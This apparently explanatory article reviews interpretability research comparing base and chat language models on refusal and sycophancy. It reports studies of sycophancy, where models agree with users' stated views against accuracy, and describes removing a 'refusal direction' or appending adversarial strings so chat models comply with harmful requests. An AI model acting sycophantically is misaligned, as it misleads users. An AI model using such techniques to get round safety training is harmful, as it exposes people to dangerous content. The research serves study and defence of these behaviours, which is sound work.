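# What the study of base language models misses about refusal, sycophancy and the assistant persona

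## Base models, chat models and the tokens between a question and its answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Developers build one in two broad steps. They first train the network to predict the next token across a very large collection of web pages, papers and computer code. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then train the base model further on conversations until it answers users as an assistant, which makes it a chat model. Chat training means everything done to turn the base model into the chat model.

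Interpretability research studies how such networks produce their outputs by measuring and altering the numbers inside them. Much of it uses base models and gives them document-style prompts, which are written as the start of an ordinary text. This is a sensible way to study how a network recalls a fact or matches a verb to its subject. It is less obviously suited to three behaviours that matter for safety and that people usually attribute to chat training: refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and the assistant persona (the default character in which a chat model answers, with its self-description, tone and values). How much a study of base models can reveal about these behaviours depends partly on what chat training does to the network and partly on the format in which the model receives a conversation.

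### What chat training adds

In base training, the network assigns a probability p to the token that actually came next at every position in a text, and training lowers the average of −log p. No speaker in the text has a special status, so a base model that continues an interview will write the questions as readily as the answers.

Chat training changes the training data and, in its later stages, the objective. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts the next token, but in example answers to users. Preference training takes two answers to the same request and shifts probability towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a score determines which of them become more likely. The number and order of these stages vary between models. The model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) went through five: supervised fine-tuning, further supervised fine-tuning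 on long inputs, reinforcement learning, preference training, and alignment with a charter.

Chat training makes up a tiny share of a model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for matching a model's output to its training text, gives the token counts for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model: 4,575 billion for pretraining, 34 billion for a middle stage and 1.6 billion for chat training. Chat training therefore accounts for about one token in 2,900. This ratio makes it plausible that chat training often reuses what the base model already computes, but doesn't prove it, because a little training at the end can change behaviour a great deal.

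The boundary between base and chat models is also less clean than the names suggest. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the successor family, reports deliberately adding instruction data and reasoning traces to the middle stage of base training to prepare the model for chat training. In a small trial, the developers included conversations with the special markers that open and close a speaker's turn, and the resulting base model began to emit those markers in its output. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same layout written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. Most of the fall came from disrupted answer parsing, so the trial is not evidence that the model had lost its arithmetic, but it does show that special markers can disturb a base model in a way that the same layout in ordinary text does not. The developers left out the chat formatting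 and used simple line breaks between messages.

PLaMo 2's pretraining, by contrast, already included some chat capability and tagged certain tasks with input and output roles that the later chat format adopts (*PLaMo 2 Technical Report*, 2025). "Base model" therefore means somewhat different things in different model families, and a behaviour that one base model lacks may well appear in another.

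Researchers still have decent reasons to study base models. A base model has a single, exactly known training objective, and a document-style prompt resembles its training text. Web text for collecting measurements is plentiful. Chat models go through several further stages of training, and many developers keep the data for those stages private. In the introduction to *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) remark, without surveying the field, that early work with sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal state into readable parts, concentrated on base models and that interest is now moving towards chat models. Research on refusal often starts from chat models. For example, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 of them in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

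### One question, written two ways

The request "How do I kill the lights in my room?" is a useful example because it is harmless but contains a verb that sounds dangerous. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same sentence as an example of a harmless instruction.

For a base model, Meta's format page, *Llama 3.1*, prescribes only a marker for the start of the text and then the text itself. If the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) gives each word and the question mark one token, the prompt "How do I kill the lights in my room?" has eleven tokens, including the start marker. In a document, many things could follow the question mark, such as a reply, a second question from the same person, or the date of a forum post.

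A chat model receives the question inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks who is speaking. Here is the Llama 3 version, without the optional system message, which can give the model general instructions at the start.

| Position | Token | Part of the prompt | Which part of the question can influence the activation here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker for the start of the text | template, before the question | none |
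| 2 | marker that opens a role name | template, before the question | none |
| 3 | "user" | template, before the question | none |
| 4 | marker that closes a role name | template, before the question | none |
| 5 | two line breaks, as one token | template, before the question | none |
| 6–14 | "How", "do", "I", "kill", "the", "lights", "in", "my", "room" | the user's message | the words up to and including this one |
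| 15 | "?" | the user's message: last instruction token | all of it |
| 16 | marker for the end of a turn | post-instruction token | all of it |
| 17 | marker that opens a role name | post-instruction token | all of it |
| 18 | "assistant" | post-instruction token | all of it |
| 19 | marker that closes a role name | post-instruction token | all of it |
| 20 | two line breaks, as one token | post-instruction token | all of it |

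The first token of the answer comes at position 21. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that every prompt in this format ends with the last user message, followed by the header that announces the assistant. Arditi and colleagues call the tokens at positions 16 to 20 "post-instruction tokens". The number of these tokens varies between model families, but within a family they are the same for every request.

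Whether a base model has seen any part of these markers in training depends partly on the tokenizer. In Llama 3, each marker is a single token with its own vocabulary entry, such as 128009 for the end-of-turn marker. PyTorch's *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data* warns that these extra tokens are untrained in the base model, which means their vectors contain nothing learned, and recommends the plain format there. Llama 2 tagged the user's message with a short capitalised abbreviation in square brackets, which the tokenizer split into brackets and letters that occur in ordinary documents. A Llama 2 base model has therefore at least seen the pieces of its template.

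Developers keep adding dedicated markers because they have practical advantages. *Apertus 1.5* mentions that raw brackets merge with neighbouring characters into hundreds of different vocabulary tokens, which makes them hard to mask reliably. Its template also always includes a system block, even if it is empty, so that user text cannot end up in that slot.

### Why the question reaches the later template tokens only

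Llama and the other models at issue are transformers. A transformer keeps one long vector for each token position, the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. The vector at position i starts as the learned embedding of the token there. Each layer then adds two things to it:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ ← xᵢ + MLP(xᵢ)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position by itself. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. It takes a weighted sum over other positions, and the weight that position i gives to position j is

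aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + mᵢⱼ)

where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors computed from the residual stream at the two positions, d is their length, and m is the causal mask. The mask is 0 when j is at or before i, and minus infinity when j comes later. The softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero. Later tokens therefore contribute nothing to earlier ones.

The vector at position i, in any layer, therefore depends only on tokens 1 to i. The embedding at i depends only on token i, and each layer updates the vector at i using only the vectors at positions 1 to i. So if a researcher replaces the question about the lights with a request for bomb-making instructions, the activations at positions 1 to 5 stay the same, apart from rounding. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) leaves the opening part of the template out of its analysis for this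 reason.

At positions 16 to 20, by contrast, the model can attend to all ten tokens of the question. The text at these positions is always the same, so when the activation at the word "assistant" differs between two requests, the requests must have caused the difference. However, a longer request also pushes the template tokens to later positions, which can itself alter their activations. Leong and colleagues controlled for this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of the same number of tokens.

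Causal attention means the post-instruction tokens can hold information about the request, in a base model as much as in a chat model, but training determines what information actually moves there. The question mark at position 15 also has access to the whole question, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and so does the last token of the document-style prompt. But the question mark doesn't establish that the user has finished, because another sentence could follow it. By position 16 the turn is over, and by position 18 the prompt has named the assistant as the next speaker. A bare document has no equivalent positions. In Llama 3 8B, Arditi and colleagues found their best candidate for the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, at the end-of-turn marker, the fifth token from the end.

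### Tools for measuring and altering activations

Most experiments on these questions combine a handful of techniques. Four of these techniques work directly on the residual stream, at a layer and position the researcher chooses.

The simplest way to find a direction for some concept is to subtract two averages. Let x(t) be the activation for prompt t, A a set of prompts with the property of interest, and B a set without it. The mean-difference direction is

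r = (1/|A|) Σ x(t) over t in A − (1/|B|) Σ x(t) over t in B

The calculation always returns a direction, because any two sets of prompts differ somehow. r will include differences in topic, length or style along with the intended one, so we learn little from a direction until someone has intervened on it.

Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

with α setting the strength. If harmless requests now produce the behaviour, then the direction is sufficient to bring it about, at least at that strength. Ablation tests the converse. With r̂ = r/‖r‖, the same direction scaled to length one, it subtracts the projection of the activation onto r̂:

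x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

Suppose activations had two dimensions, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10). The projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, and ablation leaves (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along r̂. Ablation removes all of the direction that is present, whereas steering with a negative α subtracts a fixed amount and may overshoot. If the behaviour disappears under ablation, it depended on that direction. Arditi and colleagues steer in one layer but ablate in every layer, at every position. If they ablated in only one layer, later layers could add the direction back.

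Activation patching needs no direction. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures how some quantity m changes:

effect = m(first input, with the copied activation) − m(first input)

In Leong and colleagues' example, the first input is a request to make a bomb, the second is a request to read a book, and m is the probability that the model complies. If copying the activation at one position raises that probability sharply, the activation there had a large influence on the decision. Researchers can also patch between models, such as from a chat model into its base model. This makes sense only to the extent that the two models still use their dimensions in the same way. That is plausible when one started from the other's weights, but it needs checking.

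The fifth tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, ideally with a meaning that a person can name, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction in the residual stream. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

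The first term rewards a faithful reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of all latents, and it keeps most of them at zero but also shrinks the rest. A variant called JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage by giving latents a threshold and penalising only the number that are active. Li and colleagues use 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

Researchers compute a mean-difference direction from prompts they pick for the behaviour in question. They train an SAE on a large sample of activations, collected in advance and usually without any particular behaviour in mind. The choice of that sample is easy to overlook.

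### Three reasons why a mechanism may escape

Suppose someone runs a base model on documents, inspects it with an SAE and finds no mechanism for refusal. Three things could explain this, and each calls for a different remedy.

The base weights may not compute the behaviour. In that case chat training built the mechanism, and no prompt or tool will find it in the base model. To test this, researchers can give the base model a situation in which the behaviour ought to appear, such as a plain-text transcript between a user and an assistant, or steer it with a direction from the chat model. If the base model shows the behaviour, this explanation is wrong, at least in its strong form. If it does not, that does not prove the explanation, because the mechanism may still be there and need a different prompt. Researchers can also use crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on both models at once,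 to check whether individual latents are present in the base model.

A mechanism that operates at the end-of-turn marker, or at the word "assistant" in the header, cannot run on a prompt that contains neither. Varying the prompt while holding the weights fixed tests for this. Zhao and colleagues did so with three chat models, which refused harmful requests less often when the post-instruction tokens were removed. The reverse test, adding the template to a base model, is harder to interpret. The markers are untrained in the Llama 3 base model, so a failure could come from the missing mechanism or from meaningless input vectors. Role names in ordinary text avoid this problem, and the *Olmo 3* trial suggests that base models handle them reasonably well, but they are not the tokens at which the chat model's mechanism operates.

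Finally, researchers may have fitted the SAE to text in which the behaviour is rare. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training allocates them where they reduce the average error most. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of the training tokens, and a dedicated latent would reduce the error by e each time, the average error falls by p × e. For refusals in web text, p is small. For the template markers it is practically zero, so no latent ever adapts to them, and the latents that activate at those positions are ones the SAE learned for something else. This can happen even when the researcher studies a chat model with a proper template. Researchers can fix it by keeping the model and the prompt and refitting the SAE on conversations, as Li and colleagues do. They feed in each conversation separately, in the model's own template, instead of joining texts and cutting the result into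 blocks of 2,048 tokens.

More than one of the three explanations can be true. If a study pairs a base model with documents and a web-text SAE, any or all of them could explain a null result. Separating them requires changing one thing at a time, which is sometimes impossible because the base model has not been released, as with Qwen 3 32B, which the Olmo developers compare with their own model.

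## Refusal before and after chat training

Refusal is convenient to test first because researchers can provoke it with a harmful request and usually recognise it from the opening words of the answer. It also has a candidate mechanism, the refusal direction, which researchers extracted from chat models in 2024 and then looked for in base models. The results in base models depended on the model, the prompt and whether researchers added or removed the direction.

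### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, put each in the chat model's template, and computed a mean-difference direction for each combination of layer and post-instruction token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions.

They tested the candidates on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They chose the direction whose ablation reduced refusals most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions and ablating it barely changed the model's predictions for them. To save time, they estimated the probability of a refusal from the first token of the answer, without generating the rest. Gemma 2B, for example, usually starts a refusal with "I". They also excluded the layers nearest the output, since a direction there might only stop the model from writing "I"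 without affecting whatever led it to refuse.

In nine of the 13 models, the best direction came from the last token of the prompt. In three it came from the fifth token from the end, and in Gemma 2B from the second-to-last. The layer varied from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way through the network. Arditi and colleagues searched only the template tokens, so these results don't show that refusal depends only on those tokens. Nobody can apply the method unchanged to a document-style prompt, which lacks them.

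The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals across the set, and in Llama 3 8B the rate fell from 95% to 1%. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is a crude measure. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama 3 70B replied that it is round. That harmless answer counts as compliance. The researchers therefore also had a second model judge whether each answer was safe. For Llama 3 8B, the share of safe answers fell from 97% to 15%.

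Adding the direction instead made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two interventions are good evidence that the direction is a cause of refusal and doesn't just accompany it. The effect was also fairly specific, since scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed in most models. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

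Arditi and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not alter the model's activations. Some meaningless strings of text, when appended to a harmful request, lead a chat model to comply. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, one such string strongly suppressed the refusal direction at the last token, while random text of the same length did not. The eight attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the request, but shifted to the added string when it was present. The experiment covered only one string and one model, but it suggests that the direction also tracks refusal without any intervention.

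The claim that refusal depends on a single direction has limits. In Llama 2 7B, removing the direction led to harmful answers for 79.9% of requests without a system message, but only 22.6% with the model's default one, which contains instructions to answer safely. Qwen 7B showed little difference between the two conditions. Some refusals in Llama 2 therefore seem to depend on something other than this direction. Arditi and colleagues also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger". Zhao and colleagues later separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction.

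### Many directions that act like one control

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is incomplete or a task is beyond their abilities. If a single direction controlled all refusals, each kind should yield roughly the same direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven groups of requests in two chat models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The groups included hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that look dangerous.

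Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a similarity of 0.917. The direction for general safety refusals had a similarity of only 0.127 to the one for incomplete questions, so the eleven directions are not all the same.

Adding any of the eleven directions to the activations nevertheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues assembled 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts so that the unmodified model refused half of each. At a high steering strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the harmless ones. The refusals differed in wording. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it isn't human, while the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and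 colleagues attribute the common effect to a core of sparse-autoencoder latents that all eleven kinds of refusal share.

Near-total refusal leaves little room for differences, so part of this uniformity may be a ceiling effect. Joad and colleagues found a similar trade-off at lower strengths, but some of the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. Its tests with random directions indicate that the rise in refusals is specific to refusal-related directions, rather than a chat model's response to any sufficiently large disturbance.

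Ablation showed clearer differences between the directions. In Gemma, removing any of the safety-related directions cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 50% to 15% or less. Removing the directions for incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests, or for questions that treat the model as a person, left the refusal rate between 34% and 45%. The idea of a single control therefore fits the results for inducing refusals better than the results for removing them.

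In Llama 3.1 8B, ablation hardly worked with any of the eleven directions, and the model still refused between 35% and 64% of harmful prompts. Joad and colleagues suggest that this model has redundant pathways to refusal. But Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ablated a refusal direction in the same chat model, and refusals fell from 98% to 1%. They had searched across layers and token positions for the most effective direction, whereas Joad and colleagues took theirs from a fixed position in the middle layers. The two studies also used different prompts and counted refusals differently. The search probably explains at least part of the gap. If so, a failed ablation in a chat or base model can mean that researchers picked a poor direction, not that the model has no good one.

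### Base models that refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse. A 2024 experiment, on which Du and colleagues later built, tested whether refusal begins with that training, using three pairs of base and chat models. Two of the pairs were Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B with their official chat versions. The third was LLaMA 1 7B with Vicuna 7B, a chat model that other developers had trained from it.

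On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The chat models refused 90% and 3%. Chat training thus roughly doubled the models' existing rate of refusing harmful requests.

The prompts matter a great deal for interpreting these numbers, because they were all formatted as conversations rather than as the usual document-style text, such as the opening of an article. Qwen's base model received the same chat template as its chat version. Gemma's received a slightly altered template, and LLaMA's received a plain-text transcript that labelled the request with "USER" and the reply with "ASSISTANT". Vicuna's standard prompt also opens with a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant, which the experimenters removed for LLaMA so that the base model could not take its behaviour from the description.

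Each base model was completing a conversation in which somebody had just asked an assistant for something harmful. A refusal is a reasonable guess at what comes next. The word "assistant" alone probably makes it more likely, since readers would expect an assistant to be more scrupulous than some other characters. The base weights can therefore produce refusals, but an encyclopaedia article or a page of code contains no request to refuse.

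The gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests matters more than the exact rates. The experimenters looked for stock phrases at the start of each answer, which can miss unusual refusals and count confusion as refusal. Small changes to a prompt can also change a base model's output considerably. But if the base models had merely been confused, they should have "refused" harmless requests about as often as harmful ones, and they "refused" only 3% of the harmless ones.

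Chat training doesn't guarantee refusal either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that released chat models vary widely, and that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. It therefore refused at most about 30%, a smaller share than the average base model refused in the 2024 experiment, though the two sets of requests were different. Base and chat models differ in how often they refuse, and the ranges overlap.

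The experimenters then asked whether base and chat models refuse by the same mechanism. They computed a refusal direction from each base model and each chat model, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Adding either direction to the base model's activations raised its refusals of harmful requests to over 88% and also made it refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating either direction from the base model almost eliminated its refusals. So in these two base models, a direction taken from the chat model was enough to produce refusal and necessary for most of it. Joad and colleagues interpret the experiment as a sign that chat training amplifies a mechanism already present in the base model.

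LLaMA 1 7B did not fit this pattern. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests and responded to steering, but ablation did not noticeably reduce its refusals. Vicuna tended to explain at length why a request was wrong, while the base model gave short, blunt answers. When the experimenters steered the base model with its own direction, it often claimed not to understand the request or to be unable to fulfill it. Ablating Vicuna's own direction reduced Vicuna's refusals, but ablating the base model's direction in Vicuna did not.

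The failed ablation has at least two possible explanations. LLaMA 1 may refuse through several directions, so removing one leaves the others. Or the direction may capture the difference between harmful and harmless topics, and only partly the decision to refuse. Joad and colleagues ran ablations across eleven kinds of refusal in chat models but did not test base models. Running the same ablations on base models might help distinguish these explanations.

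### What "base" means when the training data contains conversations

The Qwen and Gemma base models may simply have learned to imitate another company's chat model. Both learned from data collected after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, people have posted large numbers of chatbot conversations on the web, many of which contain polite refusals. If the models were imitating those conversations, the result would be weak evidence of what a model learns from ordinary documents.

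Developers can also add such material on purpose. Qwen 2's developers stated that they included instruction data in pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. They have not disclosed enough about its predecessor Qwen 1.5, the model in the experiment, to establish whether it had similar data, but it would not be surprising if it did. Developers have since become more open about the practice, as the reports on Olmo 3 and PLaMo 2 illustrate.

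Filtering is a subtler influence. Google's developers filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unwanted or unsafe text. Suppose a collection of web pages contains 100 exchanges in which someone asks for something harmful, and the other person refuses in 10 of them and helps in 90. If a filter removes 80 of the exchanges with helpful replies and none of those with refusals, 10 of the remaining 20 exchanges end in a refusal. The refusal rate rises from 10% to 50%, even though no refusals were added. Whether Gemma's filter had a similar effect is unknown, but because it could have, even a collection without any chatbot text may not reflect how people normally respond.

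LLaMA 1 is the main evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain refusal in base models. Its web data dates from before ChatGPT, and its other training data, such as books and code, is small and unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a publicly documented collection called the Pile, refused 13% when given a plain-text transcript. When the prompt began with Vicuna's description of a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, although many of its refusals were statements that it didn't understand. This shows how much one sentence of context can change a base model's refusal rate, but not that Pythia recognised the harm, because there is no matching rate for harmless requests.

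A simpler source for these refusals may be ordinary web text, where people often write that they're sorry but can't help, or that they don't know how to do something. This would explain why the older base models' refusals are more often claims of inability than objections on principle.

The date of the training data is also a poor predictor of refusal rates. Llama 3.1 8B came out well after ChatGPT, but Du and colleagues found that its base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, less than half the rate of LLaMA 1. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of requests. Still, if chatbot text on the web were the main cause of refusal in base models, we would expect the newer model to refuse more.

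Contamination may still explain why Qwen and Gemma refused in the style of a chat model and why their refusal directions matched those of their chat versions so well. LLaMA 1, an older model with cleaner training data, showed neither feature. But it was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so this one comparison cannot separate the effect of cleaner data from the effect of lower ability.

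The models' handling of chat templates raises the same issue. Qwen's base model answered sensibly in its own chat template. This would be surprising if it had never seen the markers or anything like them, but it doesn't prove that the pretraining data contained conversations in that format. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given the official template. It began to answer after the experimenters renamed the replying role from "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the role names, while keeping the turn markers. They made both changes together, so it is unclear which one helped.

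Testing only the official template would probably have led to the false conclusion that Gemma's base model does not refuse. Adapting the prompt avoids this mistake but introduces a second difference between the base model and the chat model.

Conversations in the pretraining data also make "base" ambiguous. Qwen 1.5 is a base model by training objective if its developers only trained it to predict the next token. It might not be one by training data, because supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to predict the next token of an assistant's answer. The definition by training data matters when studying whether documents other than assistant conversations give rise to refusal, and the best candidates for that are models with public training data, such as Pythia. Contamination matters less when studying what a particular company's chat training added to a particular model. That involves comparing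 the weights before and after chat training, and if the earlier weights already produce refusals, chat training did not create them.

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving refusal out of their tests on base models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which studies how well measurements of internal states carry over between models, tests base models on correctness and sentiment but not on refusal, because they "do not refuse reliably". Its four base models include Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The omission is understandable given refusal rates like Llama's 21%, but it means that the comparison doesn't cover refusal in base models.

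### Carrying a direction from base to chat

A researcher who studies a base model to understand its chat version needs findings to carry over from base to chat. The 2024 experiment mostly tested the reverse, by taking a direction from the chat model and applying it to the base model. Du and colleagues tested transfer from base to chat, using the same Qwen and Gemma models as the 2024 experiment and also Llama 3.1 8B.

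Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and, like Arditi and colleagues, selected the most effective one for each model. They then applied the base model's direction to the chat model and compared its effect with that of the chat model's own direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Chat model | Harmful requests refused, no intervention | Chat model's own direction ablated | Base model's direction ablated | Harmless requests refused, no intervention | Chat model's own direction added | Base model's direction added |
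|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that transfer from base to chat is limited. This is clearly right for Gemma and Llama, where the base model's direction had little effect when ablated or added. They also describe the Qwen result as unsuccessful, which understates the transfer they measured. Ablating the base direction cut the Qwen chat model's 85% refusal rate by 72 percentage points, compared with 81 for the chat model's own direction. Only the addition test showed a weak effect. Studying the Qwen base model alone would therefore have been enough to find a direction on which most of the chat model's refusals depend.

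These findings are consistent with the 2024 experiment. Du and colleagues say that transfer works from chat to base but not from base to chat. Their own experiments test only base-to-chat transfer, so they rely on the earlier work for the claim that chat-to-base transfer works. The 2024 experiment's only base-to-chat test, ablating LLaMA 1's direction in Vicuna, also failed.

It may still seem odd that Gemma's chat direction controls refusal in the base model while its base direction has almost no effect in the chat model. Similarity between two directions is symmetric, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. Suppose that an activation has strength s along a model's own refusal direction ĉ, and that a researcher ablates another direction b̂ at an angle θ to it. What remains along ĉ is

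s(ĉ − (b̂ · ĉ)b̂) · ĉ = s(1 − cos²θ)

If the cosine similarity is 0.8, ablation leaves 36% of the original strength in either model. Suppose that a model refuses when the strength exceeds 1, and that a typical harmful request reaches 1.2 in the base model and 5 in the chat model. Ablation then leaves about 0.43 in the base model, which stops refusing, and 1.8 in the chat model, which still refuses. The asymmetry could therefore arise simply because chat training has made refusal stronger. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores that researchers ablate at every layer, but it shows that transfer from base to chat can fail without a completely new mechanism.

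This explanation works less well for Llama 3.1. Du and colleagues report a very low similarity between its base and chat directions. If the cosine were 0.2, ablating one direction would leave 96% of the other's strength. Ablating the base direction had little effect even in the base model, where refusals fell only from 21% to 17%, a difference of four requests in a hundred that could easily be chance. Adding it made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests. In LLaMA 1, too, steering produced refusals but ablation did not remove them. The base direction can therefore trigger refusal in both Llama models, but there is no good evidence that the base models normally use it to refuse.

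The prompt format complicates all of these comparisons. Du and colleagues used official chat templates for the chat models, but gave the Llama base model a plain-text transcript and the Gemma base model the same kind of altered template as in the 2024 experiment. Only Qwen received the same template in its base and chat versions, and its best direction was at the same layer and the same final token in both. Qwen is also the only family in which ablation carried over well from base to chat.

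In Llama, the best position was the final template token for the chat model but the fourth token from the end for the base model. If the line break, the word "Assistant" and the colon each take one token, that fourth position is the end of the user's message. So the low similarity between the two directions may partly reflect differences in position and format, not only the effect of chat training on the weights. Qwen's base model may already have learned from conversations, which would also make its direction transfer better, so the Qwen results don't settle this. A fairer test would give both versions of Llama the same plain-text transcript and compare their directions at the same token.

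Du and colleagues' results for truthfulness show the problem of format more clearly. They computed a direction that separates true from false statements in the Llama base model and used it to change the chat model's verdicts. It worked about as well as the chat model's own direction, with differences of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. So their general approach can detect a representation that survives chat training. But for truthfulness they used the same format for all models, short factual statements with a question about whether they were true. The contrast with refusal is informative, but it would be stronger if the refusal prompts had also had the same format across models.

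Comparing only a base model and a finished chat model also doesn't show when the change occurs. Du and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had only supervised fine-tuning. It refused 99% of harmful requests, and ablating its own refusal direction lowered this to 79%, a much smaller drop than in the finished chat model. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, even more than the base model itself. They suggest that later preference training may have reduced a general readiness to refuse. However, different developers made the fine-tuned version with different data, so it isn't an earlier stage of Meta's chat model.

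The OLMo models allow a cleaner comparison, because their developers release checkpoints from successive stages of one training run. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) estimates refusal directions at each of these stages from 60 harmful prompts. A direction that affects refusal is present after supervised fine-tuning, and it stays closely aligned with the final one through preference training and reinforcement learning. But ablating it reduces refusals much less after supervised fine-tuning than at later stages. The stages differ in data as well as in method, so the comparison doesn't show that preference training, or any other single step, made ablation more effective. Like the Llama result, it does show that a model can refuse almost all harmful prompts before a single direction has much control over its refusals.

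## Sycophancy before and after chat training

Sycophancy is a looser category than refusal. Researchers use the word for at least three behaviours: agreeing with a view or answer the user has stated, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, and praising the user without good reason. A base model may show one of these without another, so each needs its own test. The refusal results can't be applied to sycophancy because they concern different prompts and directions.

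### Posing the behaviours to a base model

Agreement with something already in the prompt is the easiest to test. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, put a one-sentence suggestion in front of a multiple-choice question. In document form, such a prompt might read:

> I think the answer is B. Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? A. Mercury. B. Venus. C. Earth. D. Mars. Answer with a single letter only. Answer:

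The researchers measured the probability of each letter as the next token. In chat form, everything up to "only." becomes the user's message, and "Answer:" becomes the first word of the assistant's turn. The wording is the same, but nothing in the document version identifies who "I" is or who is answering.

A prompt that tests how a model responds to an objection has to include both the answer and the objection. A base model can continue a transcript in which one speaker answers "A" and another replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." But the researcher has to choose labels for the speakers, and those labels can influence how the model continues.

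Praise is even harder to interpret in a base model. The model can continue a transcript in which someone shares a poem, but the second speaker could as easily be a friend as a stern editor. Unearned praise from a friend would be a reasonable prediction of how the transcript continues, and wouldn't show that the model tends to flatter its users.

### Matching a stated opinion

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models short invented biographies, each ending with a question on which the person had already taken a side. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one item, in which a language researcher called Mark says he values interpretability research, then asks whether most of it is on the wrong track. The sycophantic answer is "disagree". A model that ignored the biographies would give the sycophantic answer about half the time.

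Perez and colleagues found that large models were much more likely to give the answer that matched the user's view, even without preference training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward, changed the rate very little. The researchers presented these questions to the base models in a transcript between a "Human" and an "Assistant" rather than in ordinary documents.

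A quick test on OpenAI's models and a more careful rerun in 2023 gave a very different result. In the quick test, the base models curie, davinci and code-davinci-002 matched the user on 48%, 49% and 57% of the questions about language research, while two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did so on 95% and 93%. The rerun also found OpenAI's base models neutral or very nearly so, and the base version of GPT-4 later scored 56.7% on 1,000 questions.

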